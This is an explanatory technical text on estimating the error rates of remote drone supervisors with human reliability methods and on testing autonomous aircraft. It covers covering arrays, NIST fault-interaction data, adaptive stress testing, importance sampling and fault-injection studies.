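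The methods are harder to sort into those that add factors and those that multiply them than they appear. SLIM, which Baweja and colleagues describe as an exception because it adds its factors, also multiplies their effects on the error probability. Experts rate each factor, weight the ratings and sum them into an index. SLIM then converts the index into the logarithm of the error probability, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. If one factor's rating triples the error probability and another's quadruples it, the two together multiply it by 12.

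A newer NRC method, IDHEAS, uses both operations. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021), in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, set out its general framework. Baweja and colleagues explain that it has three base factors: the availability and reliability of information, the complexity of the task, and how familiar the situation is. Each adverse base factor has its own error probability, B, drawn from a collection of human reliability data. Another 17 factors are "modifiers", each with a weight, W. For each way in which a person's thinking can fail, the calculation is:

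**Error probability = [1 − (1 − B₁)(1 − B₂)…] × [1 + (W₁ − 1) + (W₂ − 1) + …] / R**

The first bracket combines the base factors as independent chances, as in Bliss independence. The second adds the effects of the modifiers, and R allows for the person noticing and correcting the mistake. With hypothetical base probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03, the base factors give 0.049. Modifiers with weights of 3 and 2 multiply this by 4, so with no recovery (R = 1) the result is about 0.20. Multiplying the two weights instead would give about 0.30.

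This formula adds modifiers to each other but multiplies them with base factors. If the three multipliers from the worked case were IDHEAS modifiers on a base of 0.01, the result would be 0.20, the same as the sum prediction. The regulator's two methods can therefore give answers as far apart as 0.20 and 0.67 from the same figures, only because they combine the figures differently.

The data behind IDHEAS do not show which is right. Baweja and colleagues found no comparable division into base factors and modifiers in the other methods, and they conclude that IDHEAS's division needs more supporting data. Adding the modifiers also does not prevent probabilities above 1, the problem that led SPAR-H to adopt a correction. In their simulation, the formula gave such probabilities in about 1% to nearly 50% of scenarios, depending on the type of mental failure.

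The word "independent" causes some of the confusion. Baweja and colleagues suggest that addition suits independent factors and that multiplication may suit factors that are not independent. But almost all the interviewees believed that the factors influence one another, which could mean either that the factors tend to occur together or that one factor changes the effect of another. Only the second meaning is relevant to whether to add or multiply.

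### Counting the same problem twice

If a supervisor is stressed only because time is short, an analyst who multiplies the estimated chance of error by 10 for time and again by 2 for stress has counted one problem twice. Whaley and colleagues repeatedly warn against this. They tell analysts to decide which factor mainly drives performance, and to rate another factor as adverse only if it has an effect of its own.

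This mistake is easy to make because of how SPAR-H changed. In the 1995 version, a single factor covered complexity, stress, workload and available time. Its highest multiplier was 5, excluding ratings that treat error as certain. The 1999 revision split this factor into time, stress and complexity. With the same exclusion, their highest multipliers now combine to 10 × 5 × 5 = 250. An analyst who counts one difficult situation under all three factors could therefore apply a multiplier 50 times as large as the 1995 version allowed.

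In the worked case, the estimate depends heavily on this judgement. If the stress comes only from the deadline, it should drop out, leaving time and display with a corrected estimate of 0.50. If the separate screens also matter only because the supervisor has no time to look from one to the other, time is the only factor left and the estimate is 0.10. Two competent analysts could agree on every multiplier and still give estimates of 0.10 and 0.67 for the same encounter.

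One way to check whether a condition has its own effect is to imagine removing another. If the separate screens would still cause mistakes when the supervisor had several minutes, the display has its own effect. Counting two problems that share a cause is not necessarily double counting. An intermittent link may leave the supervisor less time and also leave gaps in the map, but these are separate problems and both belong in the estimate.

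Other methods handle overlap differently. In SLIM, if the experts' ratings for two factors are too closely correlated, the experts replace both with one combined scale. CREAM, a method from the 1990s, adjusts some factors to match others. Its rating for working conditions depends on five other factors, including available time and training, and changes if four of the five affect performance in the same direction. One of Baweja and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Bayesian networks, which can represent how one condition makes another more likely.

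The engineer Katrina Groth uses the term "error contexts" for sets of factors that tend to be present together when people make errors. For the delivery aircraft, an assessor could treat a storm as one such context and estimate the supervisor's error probability for the whole situation. This avoids multiplying overlapping factors, but, as with accident records, the assessor also needs data on storms in which supervisors answered correctly.

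The more factors a method uses, the more chances there are for two of them to overlap. According to Boring, methods use anywhere from one factor to 50 or more, and it is unclear how much the longer lists have improved the analysis. With eight factors, there are 28 pairs to check for double counting; with 50, there are 1,225.

### How far the nuclear figures apply

The most serious difference is the timescale. THERP treats a diagnosis within the first minute of an abnormal event as certain to fail, and SPAR-H uses that probability for "inadequate" time. Applied literally, this would count almost every quick answer from a remote supervisor as an error, including the routine confirmations that Waymo's assistants usually give promptly. Whaley and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the time available with the time the task requires. An assessor can use that comparison for an aircraft, but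 has no evidence that having just enough time increases errors tenfold when the task takes seconds instead of 20 minutes.

SPAR-H's normal conditions also assume a trained crew with written procedures and instruments that support the task. A remote supervisor may work alone, watch several aircraft and see only what the link delivers. SPAR-H has no separate factor for the number of systems one person supervises, so the assessor has to include it under stress or complexity and guess the size of its effect. Whaley and colleagues note that people's performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring, and a supervisor could spend much of a shift monitoring through long quiet periods.

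HEART, a human reliability method for industry in general, did not represent some nuclear tasks well, so its successor, NARA, introduced more recent data and task types specific to nuclear plants. Adapting a control-room method to drones is a larger change and would need at least as much work.

The list of factors, the definitions of their levels and the warnings about double counting transfer well. An assessor can use them to interview supervisors and find which conditions need attention. The probabilities are at best starting values, which the operator should replace with results from its own supervisors in realistic simulations. Even a trial of 30 attempts could distinguish between the competing estimates in the worked case, because an error probability of 0.20 would produce about 6 errors and a probability of 0.67 would produce about 20.

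### Using the estimate

Until such results exist, the assessor can try several values for the supervisor's error probability and see whether the decision changes. For example, the assessor can use the earlier model of two independent safeguards, in which an encounter fails only if both safeguards fail, and keep the aircraft's own error probability at 0.01.

| Assumption about the supervisor | Error probability | Failures per 100,000 such encounters |
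|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 0.01 | 10 |
| Three adverse factors, effects add | 0.20 | 200 |
| Three adverse factors, SPAR-H | 0.67 | 669 |
| Always wrong | 1 | 1,000 |

The choice between adding and multiplying matters only if the operator's limit is between 200 and 669 failures. The aircraft is not safe enough under either rule if the operator can tolerate 100 failures, and it is safe enough at 1,000 even with a supervisor who is always wrong.

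The choice of rule also affects how much an improvement appears to help. If the aircraft sent its request earlier, giving the supervisor normal time, SPAR-H's estimate would fall from 0.67 to 0.20, while the additive estimate would fall from 0.20 to 0.11. The reduction is about five times as large under SPAR-H. Under both rules, the extra time helps more than removing the alarm.

Independence between the aircraft's errors and the supervisor's is a stronger assumption. Whaley and colleagues explain that one error makes another more likely when both come from the same misunderstanding of the situation. They were writing about people, but a wrong map could mislead the aircraft and its supervisor in the same way. It could also lead the supervisor to give the same wrong answer to several aircraft in a row, until new information corrects the mistake. If the supervisor is wrong whenever the aircraft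 is, the expected number of failures is 1,000, the same as with no useful supervisor.

There could be more than 1,000 failures if the supervisor can overrule the aircraft, because a wrong answer could then turn a safe manoeuvre into a dangerous one. If the aircraft always obeys, the encounter fails as often as the supervisor is wrong, whatever the aircraft would have decided itself. In the worked case, that would be 20,000 failures per 100,000 encounters if the effects add, and about 67,000 using SPAR-H.

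## Choosing test cases that cover combinations

The list ranks the delivery aircraft's 81 combinations by level of concern, but an engineer with a budget for a few dozen flights still has to choose which ones to test. Working down from the top would use up the flights on the most extreme combinations and could leave common pairs of conditions untested. A covering array spreads the tests more evenly.

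A t-way combination sets the levels of t conditions and leaves the others free. For example, a lost link with stale information is a two-way combination, or pair. Nine of the 81 full combinations contain it. A covering array is a set of tests in which every t-way combination appears at least once.

The aircraft's four conditions can be paired in six ways, and each pairing has nine combinations of levels, which makes 54 pairs of levels to cover. Each test covers six of them, so covering all 54 takes at least nine tests.

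### Building a nine-test array by hand

1. Write nine rows, one for each pair of link and information levels.
2. Add the time to decide. In each row, choose the level that makes the most new pairs with the link and information levels already there.
3. Add navigation in the same way, counting new pairs with all three earlier conditions.
4. If any pair is still missing, add a row that contains it.

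If the engineer settles ties well, step 4 adds nothing and the array has nine tests:

| Test | Link | Information | Time to decide | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Complete | Minutes | Satellite |
| 2 | Full | Stale | Tens of seconds | Undetected error |
| 3 | Full | Wrong | Seconds | Inertial only |
| 4 | Intermittent | Complete | Tens of seconds | Inertial only |
| 5 | Intermittent | Stale | Seconds | Satellite |
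| 6 | Intermittent | Wrong | Minutes | Undetected error |
| 7 | Lost | Complete | Seconds | Undetected error |
| 8 | Lost | Stale | Minutes | Inertial only |
| 9 | Lost | Wrong | Tens of seconds | Satellite |

Changing one condition at a time also takes nine tests but covers only 30 of the 54 pairs. It misses all 24 pairs in which both conditions are below their best level. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, call this approach "base choice" and show that it covers 56% of pairs for any number of three-level conditions. They also cite a comparison in which base choice found as many of the 128 faults planted in five programs as two methods that cover pairs did. This could happen if most of the faults appear under a single unusual condition or a pair that base choice includes.

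The pattern of failures in the array can help the engineer diagnose the cause. If a lost link always causes a failure, tests 7, 8 and 9 fail and the other six pass. If only test 9 fails, the cause could be any of its six pairs or a larger combination, because no other test repeats any of those pairs. The engineer can then repeat test 9 three times, restoring the link in one run, the information in another and the time in the third to its best level. If restoring either the link or the information prevents the failure but restoring the time does not, the likely cause is the pair of lost link and wrong information.

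### The triples that nine tests miss

The levels of link, information and time combine into 27 triples, and nine tests can cover only nine of them. The combination of a lost link, wrong information and seconds to decide is among the missing 18. Test 9 comes close but allows tens of seconds. An engineer could truthfully report that the tests covered every pair of levels, even though they left out one of the worst triples on the ranked list.

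The engineer can cover the feared triple without adding a test by swapping "seconds" and "tens of seconds" throughout the table. Test 9 then contains it, and the array still covers all 54 pairs. However, the array still covers only nine of the 27 triples, so the swap drops others.

Six extra tests would cover every triple in which all three conditions are below their best level. Eight of the 27 triples fit that description, and the original array already contains two of them, in tests 5 and 9. Adding the other six brings the total to 15 tests.

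The engineer needs 27 tests to cover all 108 triples among the four conditions. In the table below, each cell under a time heading represents one test and gives its navigation level.

| Link | Information | Minutes | Tens of seconds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Complete | Satellite | Inertial only | Undetected error |
| Full | Stale | Inertial only | Undetected error | Satellite |
| Full | Wrong | Undetected error | Satellite | Inertial only |
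| Intermittent | Complete | Inertial only | Undetected error | Satellite |
| Intermittent | Stale | Undetected error | Satellite | Inertial only |
| Intermittent | Wrong | Satellite | Inertial only | Undetected error |
| Lost | Complete | Undetected error | Satellite | Inertial only |
| Lost | Stale | Satellite | Inertial only | Undetected error |
| Lost | Wrong | Inertial only | Undetected error | **Satellite** |

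Each condition's levels are numbered 0, 1 and 2 from best to worst. In the table, the navigation level is the remainder when the sum of the link, information and time levels is divided by 3. The levels of any three conditions therefore determine the fourth, so each triple appears exactly once. The feared triple is in the bottom right-hand cell.

These 27 tests are a third of the 81 full combinations. They include the first combination on the ranked list and one other from the top six. The engineer can add the remaining four by hand, for a total of 31 tests. A failure that occurs only when all four conditions are at particular levels could still be among the 50 combinations left out.

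### Covering some conditions more deeply than others

If the engineer adds the aircraft's remaining energy as a fifth three-level condition, no set of 27 tests covers every triple. A variable-strength array needs fewer tests because it covers triples, or larger combinations, only among the conditions that matter most, and pairs among the rest.

The 27 tests above can serve as one. The engineer adds a column for energy and sets its level number to the remainder when the link level number plus twice the information level number is divided by 3. The array still covers every triple of the original four conditions, and it also covers every pair that includes energy. Eight more three-level conditions, such as wind or payload, could be added with the same pair coverage and no extra tests.

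The saving depends on choosing the right conditions for deeper coverage. The table of fallbacks is a good guide to which conditions to choose, starting with link, information and time. If low energy also matters in triples, for instance because it rules out holding position when the link is down and the landing site is occupied, this array covers only some of those triples.

### Larger arrays and impossible combinations

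The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distributes free software that builds covering arrays for combinations of two to six conditions. One of the main algorithms is IPOG, which NIST's *Combinatorial testing* lists among the field's founding work. The hand method above is a small version of it. To cover t-way combinations, IPOG starts with every combination of levels for the first t conditions, then adds the other conditions one at a time. For each new condition, it first gives every existing test the level that covers the most new combinations, then adds tests for any combinations still missing.

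The algorithm may not find the smallest array because it makes one choice at a time. In row 5 of the hand-built table, "minutes" and "seconds" would each cover two new pairs. Choosing "seconds" leads to nine tests. If the engineer chooses "minutes" and settles later ties in favour of the better level, two pairs remain uncovered after time has been added, so a tenth test is needed.

The number of tests needed to cover all pairs grows slowly with the number of conditions. According to Kuhn and colleagues, fewer than 27 tests can cover all pairs for any number of three-level conditions below 60. Changing 59 such conditions one at a time would take 119 tests. The number grows much faster with the size of the combinations and the number of levels, because covering all t-way combinations of conditions with v levels takes at least v^t tests. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions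 and Implications for Software Testing*, consider a device with 20 inputs of ten values each. One tool covers all pairs of input values with 180 tests, but covering all four-way combinations may take 20,000. A simulator could run that many tests, but few operators could carry them out in flight.

Some arrays contain combinations that cannot occur. Suppose a redesigned aircraft stores no traffic data, so that it can never have complete information after losing its link. Test 7 in the nine-test array is then impossible. If the engineer simply deletes it, the array also loses the test's other five pairs, such as a lost link with seconds to decide, because each appears nowhere else. The software avoids this if the tester declares the impossible pair at the start. It removes that pair from the list to be covered and builds the array only from tests that can be run. By hand, two replacements are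 enough:

- lost link, wrong information, seconds to decide, undetected navigation error
- full link, complete information, seconds to decide, undetected navigation error

The resulting ten tests cover all 53 remaining pairs. A combination that is possible but too dangerous to test in flight should stay on the list, since the aircraft could still meet it in service. The engineer can run it in simulation or record it as untested.

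### Measuring the coverage of existing tests

Many organisations already have a large collection of tests and don't want to start again. A reviewer can measure the collection's coverage by listing the levels in each test, ticking off every pair of levels that occurs together, and seeing which pairs are left. The same method works for triples.

Kuhn and colleagues show why one percentage may not be enough to describe test coverage. In their example, four on/off conditions form six pairs, each with four possible combinations of levels, for a total of 24. Four tests cover 19 of these combinations (79%), but only two of the six pairs have all four combinations covered (33%). A supplier could accurately quote the higher figure and a critic the lower, so a report should give both and list the missing combinations.

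They also describe spacecraft software with 82 variables, for which engineers had carefully written more than 7,000 tests without using covering arrays. The tests included every pair of values for 82% of the pairs of variables, but missed at least one pair of values for each of the other 18%. The engineers had designed the tests to check normal operation, fault scenarios and performance, so a covering array would have supplemented them without replacing them.

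For the delivery aircraft, the nine one-at-a-time tests and six extra link-loss tests described earlier cover only 36 of the 54 pairs. Nine well-chosen tests would have covered them all.

A test should count only towards the conditions that actually occurred, which may differ from those planned. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, measured this difference for driving simulators that use AI to generate traffic scenes. Of 360 requests, 304 fully produced the requested conditions and 56 did so only in part. They also exclude duplicates and failures caused by the simulator itself. In a flight test, if a link planned as "intermittent" works perfectly throughout, the flight counts only towards a full link.

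A combination counts as covered once it has been tested, whatever the result. Even a pass is weak evidence that the system can handle the combination if it was tested only once. If the aircraft fails in 12% of encounters with a lost link and a short deadline, as assumed earlier, it will pass a single test of that pair 88% of the time. The number of runs each combination needs has to be decided separately.

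### The failure records behind the method

NIST bases its argument for covering arrays on records of software failures. Its researchers counted how many conditions had to be present together to trigger each failure. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a microwave oven that fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, which counts as two conditions.

| Software | Records | Faults that tests of all pairs would reveal | Most conditions needed by any failure |
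|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls from a 15-year period | 97% | 4 |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server, early releases | Bug reports | More than 70% | 6 |
| Remote Agent, NASA software that planned a spacecraft's operations without human help | Bugs found in testing | Over 80% of two kinds of planning flaw, about half of engine and interface bugs | Not studied |

They also analysed 329 error reports from a scientific data system that NASA was developing. Its failures generally took more conditions to trigger than those of the medical devices, but the overall pattern was the same. No failure needed more than six conditions in any of the software for which researchers had counted them.

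Some failures need only one condition. *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?* (Kuhn, 2024), a set of slides, gives their share as 65% for medical devices, rising to 96% when failures that need two conditions are included. The share varies widely between products. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that tests of pairs could identify 50% to 97% of faults, depending on the study. Kuhn (2024) adds that products differ less as the number of conditions rises, and that heavily tested or widely used software has fewer single-condition failures left. An engineer who has removed the easy faults from a mature aircraft should therefore expect tests of pairs to reveal a smaller share of the rest.

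NIST derives its "interaction rule" from these records. The rule states that most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three, four or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering four-way to six-way combinations for very strong assurance. It describes such testing as "effectively exhaustive" but acknowledges that the testing cannot guarantee finding every defect.

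The records may understate how many conditions a failure can require. The medical device study began with 342 recalls, but only 109 had enough information to count the conditions, and complicated failures may be the hardest to document. According to NIST, none of the 342 failures caused a death or injury, so they may not be typical of failures that do. Failures that require many conditions are also less likely to be recorded because those conditions rarely occur together. If seven independent conditions are each present in one use in ten, all seven occur together in an average of one use in ten million. The records may also overstate the number of conditions. Some browser and server reports did not make clear whether every listed condition was necessary, and the researchers counted the doubtful ones, so a failure recorded as needing six may have needed fewer.

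Running all 81 combinations of the four conditions would cover every four-way combination of the chosen levels. It would not satisfy the recommendation for the aircraft as a whole, because the recommendation applies to every input that matters, including those the assessor left out, such as rain, payload or remaining energy.

### Whether the finding holds for autonomous systems

In most of this software, a triggering combination causes a failure whenever it occurs, and testers can treat all the values within a level alike. Either assumption may fail to hold for a system that learned its behaviour from data or that acts continuously. Kuhn and colleagues warned that the method may be less effective for real-time software, in which failures can depend on the sequence of events. A covering array for the delivery aircraft specifies that the link is lost and the information is stale, but not which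 happened first or how long before the encounter each happened.

The closest evidence in their records comes from Remote Agent, which made plans without human help but did not learn. Pairwise tests missed about half of its engine and interface bugs. A later study of a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system also fitted the rule, but NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* notes that researchers had planted the module's errors, so the study shows little about errors engineers make by accident. The products in Kuhn's 2024 comparison are ordinary software, such as databases, browsers and servers.

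Results from driving are encouraging but limited. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* quotes a 2023 study by Klück and colleagues in which tests that covered triples found every type of fault the researchers were looking for in automated driving functions. Random tests and a search algorithm did not do so in every experiment. It also quotes a 2022 study of driver assistance by Birkemeyer and colleagues, in which choosing scenarios by their combinations greatly reduced the number of tests without making them less able to detect deliberately altered software. These studies compare ways of finding faults, but they don't establish how many conditions it takes to make a learned system fail in traffic.

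NIST describes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode as a combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. The number of factors depends on how finely someone divides the circumstances and which ones investigators choose to mention. The inquiry into the loss of the Tornado named eight contributory factors, but some only made the accident more likely, so they are not comparable to the conditions that trigger a software fault.

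Tests on driving software have challenged another common assumption, that a system that passes a hard test will also pass an easier one. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) used this assumption to argue that testers could concentrate on the most critical cases and greatly simplify coverage. But in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most lacked either this consistency, which they call rationality, or a second property, determinacy. An autopilot is determinate if passing a manoeuvre from one state means that it would also pass from every state along the way. They argue that coverage criteria assume determinacy, because without it a tester cannot treat a situation as covered after one success.

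Their tests excluded equipment failures, so they don't show how an autopilot behaves when it loses a link or a sensor. But the delivery aircraft could have the same problem. An engineer who tests only the worst level of each condition assumes that the middle level is easier, but a weak link can be worse than no link because it keeps resetting the aircraft's return timer.

The rule is therefore a good reason to cover pairs and triples before larger combinations, but a learned system that passes those tests may still have failures.

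### The case for covering inputs

NIST argues for using the method on autonomous systems partly because the alternatives are weak. Engineers usually measure how thoroughly they have tested software by how much of its code the tests have run. For the most critical aviation software, regulators require a strict version, in which tests must show that each condition in each decision can change the outcome by itself. NIST puts the cost of this testing at 85% to 90% or more of the development budget. Even this version reveals little about a neural network, because the network's behaviour depends on connections formed in training, while the code stays the same. Researchers have tried measuring how many of the network's neurons the tests activate, but it is unclear how closely this relates to safety.

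NIST therefore proposes measuring which combinations of inputs the tests include. Kuhn describes an experiment that shows how this can reveal a problem. Researchers trained models to recognise aeroplanes in satellite images from southern California (21,151 images) or northern California (10,849), then tested each model on the other region. The model trained on the smaller, northern set performed as well on the other region, while the one trained on the larger, southern set did worse.

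To explain this, the researchers described each image by 12 features with three levels each and compared the pairs of levels in the two sets. The northern set lacked only 2% of the southern pairs, but the southern set lacked 12% of the northern pairs. The larger training set therefore covered fewer of the combinations its model was tested on. This is a single comparison between two regions, and Kuhn says that much more work is needed to link such differences to accuracy. In *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (2024), Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues make the modest claim that the approach "can add confidence".

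Two proposals from 2026 apply combination coverage to driving. Cui and colleagues argue that driving failures often arise from interactions between context and behaviour, so they include pairs in their coverage score. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) sets out a fuller procedure for emergency steering. The engineer places tests at the boundaries between levels, builds a covering array for pairs or triples of the influential conditions, and adds tests for each known type of malfunction. The engineer then runs more tests on high-risk cases until the estimates are precise enough.

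Their case study does not use such an array. It consists of 1,880 simulations of a car approaching a truck that blocks a junction. Each batch varies two of three conditions (speed, time to collision and road friction) and holds the third fixed. They report 100% coverage of the parameter space, but this refers only to the feasible pairs of speed and time to collision on a dry road. No run combines a speed of 70 km/h, a slippery road and a two-second time to collision. The case study is more useful for showing the risk of testing too few levels of each condition. A coarse grid of 25 runs misplaced the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable crashes by up to half a second, compared with a grid of 1,165 runs.

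### The dispute over coverage criteria

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who co-wrote the autopilot tests, doubts that any of these percentages can show that testing is sufficient. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) argues that engineers cannot define "simple and relevant coverage criteria" for autonomous vehicles as they do for conventional software and hardware. Tests have to cover many road layouts and, for each layout, many positions and speeds of everything that moves. Sifakis also criticizes manufacturers for citing simulated miles, because nobody can say how those miles correspond to real ones. He still wants coverage criteria, but thinks they should come from statistical analysis of real traffic and cover all hazardous situations with high probability.

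Others report similar difficulties. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites the criticism that combinatorial methods offer no systematic way to decide what coverage is meaningful. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review conducted with industry practitioners, describes a method close to what Sifakis asks for. The method selects scenarios from real driving data, learns which values tend to occur together, and generates plausible variations. The practitioners considered it highly relevant, but it was still hard to set a coverage target and to judge how much coverage is achievable.

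The two sides disagree less than it seems. NIST's tools measure how completely a set of tests covers a stated list of conditions and levels, and Sifakis objects that nobody has a list that is both manageable and sufficient. For the delivery aircraft, the nine-test array covers all 54 pairs. If the engineer flew all nine tests with plenty of energy and then added energy as a fifth condition, those tests would cover 66 of 90 pairs, or 73%. A coverage figure therefore means little without its list. A reviewer who has the list can at least see which combinations nobody has tried, which a total of simulated miles does not show.

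The encounter must also be possible to handle, but only by responding to it. Li and colleagues warn that some methods create situations that no vehicle could handle, such as another car cutting in too late for any brakes, and then count the crash as a fault. They also warn of tests that a vehicle can pass without responding, such as reaching a green light at a speed that needs no change. For the delivery aircraft, "seconds to decide" must leave enough time for at least one manoeuvre that would work, and the obstacle must be close enough to the planned route that flying straight on would fail. Otherwise the test covers six pairs on paper without showing how the aircraft copes with any of them.

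## Searching simulations for dangerous sequences and timings

A test table with fixed levels, such as a covering array, records that the delivery aircraft lost its link but not when. If the aircraft loses the link two minutes before it meets an obstacle, its traffic information is two minutes old by then and it has probably started to return to base. If it loses the link two seconds before, its information is fresh, but it may be waiting for an answer that will never arrive.

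The order of failures matters too. If a navigation error comes first, the supervisor may notice that the aircraft is off course and correct it before the link fails, but if the link fails first, the aircraft may drift off its route with nobody able to intervene. If three faults can each start in any second of a 60-second encounter, there are 216,000 possible timings for each combination of levels. Engineers therefore use search programs to choose which timings to simulate.

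### A failure that depends on a few seconds

In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a pilot takes manual control of a small drone during its automatic take-off. They simulated the command at different delays, with 20 runs for each delay range.

| Delay before the pilot's command | Runs in which the drone failed |
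|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1 second | 100% |
| 1 to 5 seconds | 65% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 0% |

In the failed runs, the drone did not respond to the pilot's command. It starts each take-off in one control mode and switches to another a few seconds later, and the command worked only after the switch. The developers had not known this, and a tester who always waited ten seconds would not have found it. Once engineers know the cause, they can replace the delay in the test table with two levels, before and after the switch.

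### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it to test prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. The method needs a simulator, a set of disturbances (such as gusts or lost messages) with known probabilities, and a program that chooses among them.

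1. The program resets the simulator to a starting state.
2. At each time step it picks a disturbance, and the simulator moves forward and returns the probability of that disturbance.
3. The run ends when the system fails or time runs out.
4. The program scores the run.
5. It repeats the process, more often choosing disturbances that led to high scores.

The score is:

**Score = Σ log(probability of each disturbance) + R if the run ends in failure, or − d if it does not**

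R is a fixed reward, and d measures how far the run was from failure, for example by the smallest distance between two aircraft. The distance guides the search before it has found any failures. If R is large enough, the program searches first for a failure and then for a more probable one, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

Suppose one failure of the delivery aircraft requires a lost link (probability 0.02) and wrong information (0.01), and another requires a single violent gust (0.001). The first sequence has a probability of 0.0002, or a log probability of −8.5. The second has a log probability of −6.9, so the search scores it higher. An assessor looking for combinations should therefore also keep the lower-scoring failures, or start some searches with the link already lost. The tests in a covering array can serve as starting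 states.

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of choices and runs more simulations on promising branches while still trying neglected ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, found failures that were more probable than those found by tree search, and did so with less effort. The search does not need access to the system's internal workings. It can control the simulator through the seeds of its random number generator, and reusing those seeds replays a failure exactly. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the method for maritime systems whose internal workings the tester cannot see.

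For ACAS X, a failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and 100 between three, and found near-collisions in 18 and 25 of them respectively. In a comparison using the same computing time, ordinary random simulation found none. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near-collision, and the search then selected the most awkward manoeuvres it could find, so the 18% is not a failure rate in service.

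Few of the near-collisions had a single cause. In one, two aircraft were turning towards each other and crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond to an alert. The pilot then followed the advice to climb, but by then the aircraft was below the other one. Another kind of failure occurred only with three aircraft, so tests with two could not have revealed it. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages, followed the same climb rate and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem.

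The result depends on the probabilities that engineers assign to the disturbances. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one time step to the next, which does not suit a radio link. If the aircraft is sent one message a second and each has an independent 10% chance of being lost, the probability of losing ten in a row is one in ten billion. If real ten-second outages occur in one encounter in 1,000, the search will treat them as almost impossible. Engineers can fix this by making the outage part of the simulator's state, so that a failed link is likely to stay down.

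### Estimating a failure rate with importance sampling

Adaptive stress testing finds failures but does not estimate how often they happen. Importance sampling does. The tester simulates bad combinations more often than they occur in reality, then multiplies each result by a weight:

**Weight = true probability of the combination / probability of choosing it for a run**

In the earlier example, the aircraft has a lost link in 2% of encounters and only seconds to decide in 5%, and storms cause both at once in 1%. The tester runs 40,000 simulations, 10,000 under each of the four combinations, and the aircraft fails at the rates assumed before.

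| Conditions | True share of encounters | Failures in 10,000 runs | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 94% | 10 | 3.76 | 37.6 |
| Link lost only | 1% | 100 | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| Seconds to decide only | 4% | 200 | 0.16 | 32.0 |
| Both | 1% | 1,200 | 0.04 | 48.0 |
| Total | 100% | 1,510 | | 121.6 |

Dividing 121.6 by 40,000 gives 0.00304, or 304 failures per 100,000 encounters, which matches the earlier calculation. Without the weights, the result would be 3.8%, more than twelve times the correct figure.

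The weights are accurate only if the tester's figures for how often conditions occur together are accurate. If the tester assumed the conditions were independent, the share for both occurring together would be set at 0.1% instead of the true 1%. The pair's contribution to the estimate would then be ten times too small, and the estimate would drop to 222 per 100,000. Running more simulations would not correct this, because the error is in the weights.

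Dividing the runs equally among the four conditions is also a poor choice here. Ordinary encounters account for nearly a third of all failures, but the estimate for them is based on only ten failures. Equal division would need about a fifth more runs than plain random sampling to estimate the total with the same precision. Putting 75% of the runs in ordinary conditions, 3% under a lost link, 14% under a short deadline and 8% under both would need about half as many runs as random sampling.

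The method saves the most runs when nearly all failures occur under rare combinations of conditions. If the aircraft failed only when both conditions were present, the tester could simulate only that combination and would need less than a hundredth as many runs. But the estimate would then be ten times too low if the tester wrongly assumed that the two conditions were independent, and it would miss any failures that occurred under other conditions.

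Li and colleagues also mention subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, if an aircraft comes within 200 metres of an obstacle in a tenth of encounters, within 100 metres in a tenth of those, and closer than the safe distance in a tenth of those, the failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Estimating the probability of each step takes far fewer runs than estimating the failure probability directly. This method also needs correct joint probabilities.

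### Injecting several faults together

Chambers and colleagues ran the take-off test as part of a larger search of Drone Response, a system for search-and-rescue drones their research group has developed over eight years. Their tool, SaFUZZ, generates sequences of commands and disturbances and runs them in Gazebo, a robot simulator, with the PX4 autopilot software.

| What the tests varied together | Runs | Runs that failed |
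|---|---|---|
| Stage of flight, pilot's command, delay | 3,600 | 10 |
| Stage of flight, emergency command, delay, disturbances such as GPS noise | 6,480 | 56 |
| Geofence breach, pilot's command, delay | 1,080 | 11 |

The 11,160 runs took 248 hours. The researchers grouped the 77 failed runs into 11 cases. Three were false alarms caused by mistakes in the rules for judging a run, one was a fault in the autopilot, and seven were faults in how the drone changed between modes. In one of these seven, the drone crossed its geofence and began to return, but did not acknowledge the pilot's attempt to take control until it had landed. In another, GPS noise made the drone switch back and forth between landing and taking off.

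The development team had found only one of the eight real faults during 18 months of normal work, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights. This is good evidence that the search found faults ordinary testing had missed. It does not show how many of them required two conditions, because the researchers did not compare the search with runs that had only one condition. At least one fault, in which the drone ignored a command to land while it was hovering, looks simple.

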